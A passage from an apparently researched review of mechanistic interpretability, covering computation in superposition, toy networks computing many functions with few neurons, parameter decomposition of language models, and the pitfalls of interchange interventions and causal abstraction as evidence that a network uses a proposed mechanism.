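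The 0.004 figure is a rough reading of plots for one kind of circuit, so it is weak evidence about other sizes. The network had no layers dedicated to error correction. Bushnaq and his co-author think such layers could keep the computation stable for longer, but expect that fitting in many more circuits would be very difficult.

### Assumptions that failed in practice

Writing down actual weights exposed several problems that the asymptotic argument had hidden:

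- The construction needs inactive circuits to ignore weak noise, but a plain rotation treats noise like any other input. Adding an indicator fixed this and doubled the width of each circuit from two neurons to four.
- The June calculation assumed that different circuits have unrelated weights. All the rotation circuits handle their indicators in the same way, so Bushnaq and his co-author had to split the weights into a shared average and individual differences, and embed the two parts separately.
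- The earlier circuits had no biases. The rotation circuits needed them, and the new method works only if all the circuits in a layer have the same ones, which may require rescaling the circuits first.
- Active circuits must not amplify noise. The construction had always depended on this condition, but the June list of assumptions left it out.
- Some error terms that become negligible in very wide networks were large enough to matter at a width of 1,000.

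The need to change the neuron assignments at every layer had also become clear only during coding for the June version. If two circuits shared neurons in every layer, noise would keep passing between them. None of these problems refutes the scaling formula for very wide networks, but together they are a good reason to build a small working example before relying on an asymptotic argument.

### An exact construction for one active circuit

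*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) describes a network that computes D²/d² circuits without error, as long as exactly one is active. The D neurons form D/d blocks of d neurons each, and each circuit has its own pair of blocks, i and j. The input starts in block i. In the next layer, a large negative bias turns off every block except j, so only the weights from i to j have an effect, and these are the weights of the circuit's first layer. The second layer's weights then carry the signal back from j to i, and later layers continue to alternate between the two blocks.

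For D = 1,000 and d = 4, there are 250 × 250 = 62,500 pairs of blocks, so this network can compute as many circuits as the noisy construction was supposed to. It needs 258 extra neurons to keep track of i and j, and two extra layers to load the input and unload the output. For circuits with six layers, 62,500 is within a factor of two of the upper limit given by a simple count of the weights. Gibson tested a similar design, though with only one layer, using 16,384 random circuits of width 8 in a network of 1,280 neurons, which would have room for only 160 if each circuit had its own neurons.

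Gibson distrusts constructions with noise in the middle layers because neural networks can amplify small errors enormously, and asymptotic formulas leave out the constants that reflect this amplification. The rotation experiment supports this concern. But the exact construction also has a weakness, because the input has to identify the active circuit. A commenter pointed out that an input that can carry labels could also carry a coded copy of the circuit's weights. The network would then only have to carry out the coded instructions, and it could appear to contain any number of circuits. Gibson accepted this as a good argument against the set-up and suggested, as a "hacky fix", considering only circuits that are very deep compared with the width of the large network. The trick also doesn't extend directly to two active circuits, since each would switch off the block that the other needs.

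## Whether trained networks compute in superposition

People chose the weights in all of these constructions. To find out whether training produces anything similar, researchers have trained small networks on tasks with more functions than neurons. The first apparent success had another explanation, but later experiments produced sparse codes much like the theoretical ones. The evidence about language models is mixed and less direct.

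### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with a single layer of 50 neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of its 100 inputs x. Most of the inputs are zero at any one time, and the active ones lie between −1 and 1. A residual connection bypasses the neurons and adds the inputs to the output, so it can supply the x. This seems to leave the neurons with only the 100 ReLUs to compute.

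The obvious solution gives 50 of the inputs one neuron each and ignores the rest. When an ignored input is active, its squared error is ReLU(x)², which averages 1/6 for values between −1 and 1. The other 50 inputs have no error, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network reached an average error of about 0.06 and handled all the inputs about equally well, which looked like computation in superposition.

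Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should. They couldn't settle the question, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" rather than superposition. They had built the network to test parameter decomposition, a method that writes a network's weights as a sum of pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input. The method found a piece for each of the 100 inputs.

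A later version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 pieces but left the weights leading out of them as one block. The 100 pieces are weak evidence of 100 separate computations, because any layer that reads 100 inputs has a separate set of incoming weights for each one, whatever it does with them.

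### The mixing term

The residual connection caused the problem. The network represents each input as a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space before passing it to the neurons, and it reads the outputs back with dot products. Two random directions in that space typically have a dot product of about 0.03, so the residual connection adds a little of every input to every output, and the neurons have to correct for this.

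Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the network is equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons trained to output

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where x is now the whole list of inputs and M is a fixed matrix containing the unwanted overlaps with their signs reversed. They then varied M in three ways:

- **Removing it.** With M = 0, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat 0.0833. If they had been computing 100 ReLUs in superposition, the advantage should have remained.
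- **Changing its size.** They replaced M with random numbers of standard deviation σ and trained a network at each of several values of σ from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as σ rose to about 0.03, then rose again.
- **Transplanting the network.** Perhaps the mixing term only helped training find a good solution that would also work without it. To check, they trained a network with the term and then continued training without it. The loss immediately went back to the naive level.

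A short calculation shows why an extra term can make the task easier. If exactly one input is active, with a value of 1, there are 100 possible cases, and the network's 100 outputs for each case form a 100 × 100 table. The correct table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Since every output is a weighted sum of the same 50 neurons, the network's table has rank at most 50, and by a standard theorem of linear algebra its total squared error is at least 50. The obvious solution already achieves this minimum, because it gets exactly 50 diagonal entries wrong. On clean labels, no other setting of the weights could have beaten 0.0833 in this case.

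The mixing term changes the correct table so that some combinations of inputs require larger outputs than others. The network can therefore reproduce the 50 largest and lose less by dropping the rest. The same calculation for random directions in 1,000 dimensions gives a minimum loss of about 0.057, just below the trained network's loss. Bhagat and colleagues also found that the neurons mostly read and write within the 50 directions that M favours.

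They didn't fully reverse-engineer the network. Weights that they derived from M alone beat the naive loss, but did worse than the trained weights and looked different from them. How the network works is still somewhat uncertain, but little of the original evidence for superposition remains, because 0.0833 is the right baseline for the 100 ReLUs alone and the network was effectively solving a different problem.

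### A dense circuit for pairwise ANDs

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on universal AND itself. In the main experiment, a layer of 1,000 neurons receives 100 yes-or-no features, of which exactly three are on, and a trained linear readout has to recover all 4,950 pairwise ANDs. Since both features are off in most pairs, Newgas gave equal total weight to the errors from three groups of pairs: those with neither feature on, one on, and both on.

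Training found a solution in which every neuron has a substantial weight for every feature, whereas the sparse construction connects each neuron to a small random subset of the features. Each trained neuron's weights take only two values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, with no apparent pattern. The same design appeared with far fewer neurons, though with more error.

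To see how this computes an AND, take any two features, a and b. The neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights for a and b. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features on, their outputs are as follows:

| Weights for a and b | Share of neurons | Neither on | Only a on | Only b on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Positive for a, negative for b | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
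| Negative for a, positive for b | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both negative | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout follows much the same rule as for random weights. It adds the averages of the first and last groups and subtracts those of the middle two. The result is 0.25 if both features are on and 0 otherwise, so multiplying by 4 gives the AND, apart from some noise from the third active feature. Every neuron contributes to all 4,950 answers.

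Newgas estimates that this circuit is less noisy than the sparse construction when the number of active features grows more slowly than √D/log² m, for D neurons and m features. This doesn't really explain the experiment, where three features were active and √D/log² m is only about 1.5 (using natural logarithms). At this size, the formula for the sparse construction also connects each feature to 67% of the neurons, so the construction isn't really sparse. Weight decay may be a better explanation, because it penalises a few large weights more than many small ones.

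As a control, Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, and the pattern of readout weights was similar. Two-valued weights lowered the loss, but only by a constant factor. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the theorem that random weights already make pairwise ANDs available, but it provides no evidence that training builds the sparse construction. It also does not show whether a network would use so many ANDs, because the readout alone had about ten million weights.

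Sparsity mattered, as the theory predicts. When ten or more features were active, training tended to produce cruder solutions, such as adding the two features and multiplying the sum by 0.4, especially when the layer had no more neurons than features.

Interpretability methods that look for a small set of important connections are poorly suited to the dense circuit. In this network, such a method would have to discard most of the neurons that contribute to an AND, and each neuron it discarded would make the result noisier.

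### Penalising the fourth power of the error

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returned to the task of computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. They removed the residual connection, so the network had no mixing term to exploit. It learned only half of the functions when trained on squared error, but all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error.

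A single neuron with two inputs shows why the exponent matters. Suppose one input is active at a time, with a value of 1. If the neuron serves only the first input, the network makes no error when that input is active and an error of 1 when the other is. If the inputs share the neuron and it sends ½ to each output, both outputs are off by ½ whichever input is active. Summed over both cases, the squared errors come to 1 for either design, so squared error favours neither. The fourth powers come to 1 for the dedicated neuron and 4 × 1/16 = ¼ for the shared one. Penalising large errors more heavily therefore favours spreading the error over many outputs.

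The exponent doesn't have to be four, since 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also produced networks that treated all the inputs about equally.

The trained network gives each input a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that respond to it, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The weights from an input are about 0.34 to the neurons in its codeword and −0.02 to the rest. When an input is positive, the neurons in its codeword activate, and the small negative weights keep the other neurons inactive. The output weights approximately invert this code.

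Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a swap test to check that the codewords identify the inputs. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, they took the activations that one input produced in its codeword and placed them on the other input's codeword. The largest output was always the second input's, so which output is largest depends on which neurons fire and not on their exact values.

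They also tried to describe the network with as few numbers as possible. Given the codewords, they used one weight shared by all neurons inside a codeword, another shared by all neurons outside it, and one overall scale for the output. These three numbers gave a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the solution that ignores half the inputs. Codewords they generated themselves worked just as well, at 1.12 times, provided the codewords had equal lengths, used every neuron equally often and overlapped as little as possible. Random codes chosen without this care had losses of 1.7 to 1.9 times. The remaining gap comes from variations in individual weights, which they could only partly explain.

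Rebuilding the mechanism from its description gave nearly the same performance, which is much stronger evidence than a low loss alone. This supports the idea from Hänni and colleagues that neurons can be shared through sparse, nearly random codes. The network doesn't match their theory exactly, since the theory was about ANDs of yes-or-no features and the network computes ReLUs of continuous ones. Because it has only one layer, it also can't test error correction or the capacity of deeper networks.

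The computation is fairly imprecise. The output for an active input is only 81% of the correct value, because reducing it also reduces the leakage into other outputs. Under the limit on cross-talk from the previous section, the typical leak into each of the other 99 outputs must still be at least 8% of the input. With one input active, the total squared error is therefore at least 38% higher than if the network had ignored half the inputs. Computing all the outputs imprecisely may still be better if a later layer has thresholds, because that layer could remove many small errors but couldn't recover an input that the network had ignored.

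Borobia and colleagues found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks of up to 400 neurons. After training on squared error, a linear rule with a threshold could not reliably recover every feature once more than one was on. After training on the fourth power of the error, the number of active features it could reliably recover rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks got wider, but the advantage over an untrained random code shrank from 42% to 18%. Random directions may therefore provide much of the efficiency that appears to be learned.

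### A Bloom filter in a trained network

Language models don't train on the fourth power of the error, so the result might depend on an artificial loss. Concurrent work by Gibson (2026), *neural networks learn bloom filters*, reduces this concern. Gibson's network receives a few tokens from a large vocabulary, each with a random positive strength, and must assign equal probability to those tokens and zero to all others. Its loss measures the difference between two probability distributions, much as a language model's does.

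The network learned something close to a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for recording which items are in a set. A Bloom filter assigns each item a few random positions in a list and switches on the positions of every item in the set. It counts an item as in the set if all of that item's positions are on. It never misses an item in the set, but it occasionally includes an item outside the set whose positions all happen to be on.

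Gibson's network made this kind of mistake on rare inputs, giving a wrong token about the same probability as the right ones. In the example Gibson examined, the other tokens had switched on all of the wrong token's neurons. Tokens with all but one of their neurons on got much less probability. The neurons that read a token were exactly the ones that suppressed it in the output when off.

Two tasks with different losses led to sparse binary codes. Gibson can't fully explain why the correct tokens get such equal probabilities, and says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

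### Testing language models for error correction

A network that computes in superposition over many layers has to remove the interference between features without removing the features. It should therefore react more strongly to a change along a feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, June 2026) tested this prediction in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

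They took the activations at an early layer, rotated them towards a chosen direction and measured how much the activations changed near the end of the model. Small rotations had almost no effect, but the effect grew quickly beyond a certain angle. They recorded how large a rotation was needed for the effect to reach a set threshold, first for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two.

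Suppose it takes a push of a₀ along the first direction alone, or b₀ along the second alone, to reach the threshold. They fitted the mixtures that reached it, with a push of a along the first direction and b along the second, to the curve

(a/a₀)^p + (b/b₀)^p = 1.

If p = 2, the curve is an ellipse, and mixtures are as effective as the pure directions after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each. If p is greater than 2, the curve bulges outwards, and a mixture needs a larger push. As p grows without limit, the curve approaches a rectangle, and only the larger of the two components matters.

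A response with p = 2 has at most as many independent sensitivities as the layer has dimensions, so it can't favour a larger number of feature directions over their mixtures. Error correction in superposition therefore requires p > 2. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Directions | How the researchers found them | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
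| Sparse autoencoder | The most active learned features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | A search for directions with large effects on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random differences | Average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | Chosen uniformly | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

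The random differences are the best control because they differ from the contrastive directions only in lacking a shared meaning. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The contrastive result also held in the other five models and with different layers, thresholds and measures of the response.

But the effect is small. For two equally sensitive directions and p = 2.3, an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a pure direction. The true value of p may be higher, because the candidate directions are probably only approximations of the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

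A value of p > 2 can have other causes. The model may have learned a general robustness unrelated to interference, or its usual activations may lie near a curved surface, with later layers pulling small deviations back towards it. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high p isn't enough to identify a feature.

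Error correction also doesn't require superposition. A network with a separate neuron for every feature could use thresholds to ignore weak signals, which would make pure directions more effective than mixtures. The contrastive test used 33 directions, far fewer than the model has dimensions, so it didn't show that the model favours more directions than would fit at right angles. The test supports the theory's prediction of error correction, but it provides very little evidence about whether these models compute more functions than they have neurons.

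### Counting the pieces of a language model

Parameter decomposition gives a more direct estimate of how many computations a model contains. When Bushnaq and his co-author published their rotation experiment in December 2025, Bushnaq also commented informally on unfinished work decomposing models such as GPT-2 Small. These models rarely seemed to have more separable circuit pieces than neurons in a layer, and he doubted that any current model came close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

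In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) fully decomposed a small language model with four layers of 3,072 neurons each. Their method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. It had room for 38,912 pieces across 24 matrices but used only 9,972, or about 415 per matrix, compared with the model's 12,288 neurons. In the second layer, the two matrices on either side of the neurons had only 462 pieces between them.

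The number of available pieces doesn't seem to have limited these numbers. In a separate comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues varied how many pieces were available eightfold, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000.

However, the decomposition isn't complete. With only the pieces the method marked as necessary for each input, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its training. The most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces that a search found could also wreck the output, so some of those pieces probably mattered.

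The method can also undercount in the case of interest here. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a small version of Gibson's ping-pong construction, with 64 circuits in layers of width 21. Groups of eight circuits share neurons in a way that makes their weights add up to a single rank-one matrix, so a decomposition could report eight pieces instead of 64. The team added a penalty on frequently used pieces to discourage such merging, but still saw signs of pieces with two unrelated jobs.

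Even an accurate low count would be compatible with the theory. The capacity formula from the previous section allows about (D/z)² circuits of width 1 when z of them are active at once. In the third layer of this model, about 50 pieces were active for each token. With 3,072 neurons and z = 50, the formula gives about 3,800 circuits, or slightly more than one per neuron. This comparison is rough, because a rank-one piece isn't a whole circuit and the formula ignores constant factors. But it suggests that the theoretical limit of one circuit per weight, which applies only when very few circuits are active at once, is a poor guide to how many circuits a model like this contains.

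## How to show that a trained network uses a proposed mechanism

To test whether a network uses a proposed mechanism, researchers can change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as it would if it did. This is more direct than looking for signs of error correction or counting the model's pieces, which can make a mechanism more or less likely but don't show that the network uses it.

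### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain the interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, the base, but replace the activations at L with those from a second input, the source. If the hypothesis is right, then with the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

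An output of 12 wouldn't settle much, though. Each source number is 3 larger than the base number it replaces, so the output would rise by 6 if L stored the sum of any two of them. A less regular source, such as (4, 6, 9), separates the hypotheses:

| What L stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 10 |
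| z | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

For numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs to try. If the network gives the predicted output for every pair, and z passes the same test at a separate location, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that changing the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables gives the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm. In practice the match is rarely perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

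A probe could find x + y at L even if the network never used it, as in a small example that Geiger and colleagues describe.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually swap directions instead of neurons. Let h₁ and h₂ be a layer's activations for the base and the source, and let R be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The new activations are

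h₁ + Rᵀ(Rh₂ − Rh₁),

which replaces the part of h₁ that lies along those k directions and leaves the rest alone. A method called distributed alignment search trains R to make the accuracy as high as possible. The general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) allows any invertible map in place of a rotation.

This method doesn't suit representational superposition well, because a rotation can't give a separate direction to more features than the layer has dimensions. Researchers can still test one feature at a time, but a swap along its direction also carries over some interference from overlapping features.

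In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the addition test on GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers (x, y and z, each from 1 to 10) without mistakes. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the full sum. In between, x + y fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so z can't affect its computation at y. But swapping x + y gave the predicted output in only some cases, so the stored partial sum was at best part of the mechanism. Pîslar and colleagues suggest describing such a network with different algorithms for different inputs.

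The hypothesis that a layer stores the full sum scored perfectly on the swap test at every layer, including the early ones, where the network hadn't yet added anything. If a swap carries over enough information about all three source numbers, the network will give the source's answer whether or not it has already added them. A perfect score is therefore informative only if a wrong hypothesis would have scored lower.

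### Networks with known mechanisms

To test an interpretability tool, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles programs written in RASP, a programming language for transformers, into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own directions, perpendicular to those of the other variables, so researchers know where the network stores every quantity. For example, a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" becomes a network with 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input.

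Most of the weights in compiled networks are zero, and none of the features overlap. A tool that can't recover a mechanism this tidy probably won't work on a trained network. Success is weaker evidence that the tool will work, and Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a "minimum bar".

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the activations into fewer dimensions, with all other weights fixed. Six dimensions were enough for the program that counts "x". A compressed network for sorting was also almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and those of the original network was only about 0.8. The original network used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed one seemed to encode the position as a single number.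 Even this very limited training had changed the mechanism, so the source program no longer described it exactly.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new transformers to contain known circuits. During training, they swapped activations in the network and penalised it when its output differed from the program's after the matching swap. But a network can pass this test while parts outside the circuit still affect its output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the right part of the network supplies 3x, while two other parts supply x and −x, which cancel. Swapping the first part's activation always gives the right answer, but swapping only one of the other two changes the output, which it shouldn't. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped activations outside the circuit.

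Their collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. They used 16 of the networks to compare five tools for finding circuits. One tool, ACDC, clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison had been much less clear. Known circuits can therefore help researchers choose between tools. However, each network performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition, so the ranking may not apply to tools that look for computation in superposition.

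### A map that can match any algorithm

Interchange interventions are a weak test if the map between the network and the algorithm is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some invertible map perfectly matches a network with any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
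2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match each variable in the algorithm with one neuron and leave at least one spare per layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild for a large network. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a randomly initialised transformer with unlimited numerical precision almost surely meets the second condition.

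The theorem is true roughly because the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute each of the algorithm's variables and put it in its own coordinate. After a researcher swaps one of these coordinates, the inverse map can produce activations that make the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer. So the map does the computation that the researcher then attributes to the network.

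The theorem is an existence proof, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map. So Sutter and colleagues trained some. In one task, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to detect when the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the match with the expected algorithm got much worse in the third layer, which suggested that the network had used the intermediate results by then. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about location disappeared. Some nonlinear maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

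The other main task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Ann and Ben had lunch. Ben gave a book to", the model should answer "Ann". The proposed algorithm records in one bit whether the names come in the same order the second time, then uses that bit to choose the answer. An eight-layer nonlinear map matched this algorithm to the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Nonlinear maps also scored 100% on untrained models of every size. These models don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

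In practice, the maps didn't match every algorithm. On the first task, an algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector scored only about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats this problem as a modern version of an old philosophical dispute about what it takes for a physical system to run a program. Early accounts required only some mapping from the system's states to the program's states. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, which convinced many philosophers to demand more.

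### Rival explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the XOR of two inputs. They searched in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They tried every way of removing parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions in terms of logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations.
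- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might store their intermediate values. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

The activations of even a single neuron can fit more than one description. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x + y) and each input is 0 or 1, its output is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any output above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we set the cut-off at 1.5.

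Larger networks had more explanations. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number of circuit descriptions from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Part of the problem is that XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only in whether they include a redundant part. But this doesn't explain why two different algorithms both passed a causal test. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

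Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting several explanations if each helps predict or control the network. That is reasonable for steering a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a network uses a particular construction, because the test then has to rule out the rival explanations. Their other suggestions, such as giving a causal reason for every part left out of an explanation, are more useful here.

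### Judging a network by one component

Looking at one part of a network is even less reliable. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that predict closing brackets in strings such as "[()]", with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. A natural method is to attend to the last unmatched open bracket. Theorists had built a transformer that works this way, and researchers had seen similar attention patterns in trained ones.

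Wen and colleagues proved that many other attention patterns work just as well. They assumed that the first layer records only each bracket's type and depth. The second layer can then predict correctly at any length if the contributions of each matched pair of brackets cancel out. Even equal attention to every position is enough. Only the unmatched open brackets then affect the total, and later neurons can use the recorded depths to identify which one came last. Transformers with attention fixed this way were more than 99% accurate.

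Transformers trained in the ordinary way were at least 97% accurate, but most didn't learn the construction's natural attention pattern, and the patterns they did learn depended on the random starting weights. On a measure of how much two patterns differ, pairs of trained networks averaged 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for completely random patterns. Looking for the construction's pattern would therefore usually have missed a network that solved the task.

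The cancellation condition was a better guide than the construction. Under Wen and colleagues' assumptions, every perfect solution has to meet it, including any that training produces. They added a penalty for changing the output when extra matched brackets were placed at the start of the input, and the networks became more accurate on strings about 16 times longer than those in training.

The same paper proves that a single weight matrix can be just as misleading, because two transformers that do different things can have an identical matrix in the same place. Wen and colleagues point out that these results don't rule out understanding a network by studying how its parts work together.

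### The dispute over attention

In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's decisions by showing which words mattered. For trained models, Jain and Wallace (2019) searched in *Attention is not Explanation* for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. They often found such weights, and argued that these could be equally plausible explanations of the same decision.

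Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search had detached the attention weights from the rest of the model, because Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each input, whereas a real model has to compute them all with the same parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to give similar predictions with different attention. This is harder, and *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention on question-answering and inference tasks. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that when the attention does differ, we can't tell whether it is a real alternative or an artificial one unless we know which explanations are plausible for the data.

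Jain and Wallace had in effect given an existence proof by showing that other attention weights could lead to the same output. That doesn't show that the original weights misrepresent what the model did. Similarly, the cancelling network recognises the same eight athletes as the voting network, but the voting network still recognises them by voting. Jain and Wallace's result does undermine the common shortcut of seeing attention on a sensible word and concluding that the decision depended on it.

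### Making the tests harder to pass

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, the scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training, as they should if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. But the scores sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map can learn part of the task. The restriction also assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and the curved surfaces for days of the week suggest that language models don't always do this. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

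A second reply is to require correct predictions on new inputs, and Geiger, Harding and Icard also look for an answer there. Sutter and colleagues found that a nonlinear map had low accuracy on names that weren't in its training data. However, their maps did work on new examples of the same kind as the training examples, even for untrained networks. The new inputs therefore have to differ from the training examples in a way that matters to the mechanism, as new names do.

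Researchers can also repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high, it isn't evidence of anything the network learned. This control is particularly important for computation in superposition, because a wide layer with random weights already contains every pairwise AND in a readable form.

### Five checks for a construction

Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, and Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims. When a proposed mechanism starts as a construction, falsifiability means deciding in advance what evidence would count against the claim that a trained network uses it. Five checks cover most of what can go wrong.

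The construction's assumptions should hold for the real architecture and data. Researchers can list what the proof requires, such as yes-or-no features, a certain precision or a limit on how many features are active, and measure each in the model. The construction fails if a measured value is outside the range that the proof covers and nobody can extend the proof. For example, with 50 features active at once, the error-correcting network by Hänni and colleagues would save neurons only if the logic circuit it imitates had more than 15 billion gates per layer.

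The proposed mechanism should also work at the size of a real layer. Testing this requires writing down the weights at realistic width and precision and running the network. The mechanism fails if its errors are too large for the next layer to handle, or if it needs as many neurons as the obvious solution. The hand-built rotation network came close to needing that many.

Next, training has to produce the mechanism from ordinary random starts, with a loss similar to the one used for real models. The mechanism fails this check if trained networks keep solving the task another way, or if training finds it only when the weights start close to it. The result can depend on the loss, as it did when training on the fourth power of the error produced sparse codes. Failure on a toy task is weaker evidence against the mechanism than failure on realistic data, because the mechanism may have too little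 advantage over other solutions on the toy task.

Interventions should then confirm the mechanism against named rivals. Researchers should write down what each rival predicts before they look, as Li and colleagues did for state tracking, and choose inputs on which the predictions differ, as (4, 6, 9) does for addition. The mechanism fails if:

- a rival predicts the results equally well
- the predictions break down on new kinds of input
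- an untrained network scores as high
- changing parts that should be irrelevant changes the output.

If the proposed mechanism and a rival predict equally well, the question is still open, but clearly worse predictions from the proposed mechanism are a reason to reject it for that network.

Finally, the mechanism should recur in larger models, including models from different developers, under criteria fixed beforehand. It fails this test if it appears in only one model or training run, or if it accounts for less of the behaviour as models grow. Because a search tool might miss a mechanism that is present, researchers need a positive control. They could use Gupta and colleagues' training method to plant the mechanism in a network of similar size and check whether the tool finds it. If the tool reliably finds the mechanism there but not in the ordinary models, those models probably don't use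 it.

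## When a proof should change a research agenda

Running all five checks on a proposed mechanism can take years, so researchers have to decide whether to start when they have only a proof. How much the proof should influence that decision depends largely on what they believed before they read it.

### From possible to used

Let q be the chance, before the proof, that a mechanism is possible in the networks we care about. Let u be the chance that those networks use it if it is possible. A network can't use an impossible mechanism, so the chance of use before the proof is qu. The proof raises the chance that the mechanism is possible from q to 1 without changing u, so the chance of use rises by a factor of 1/q, from qu to u.

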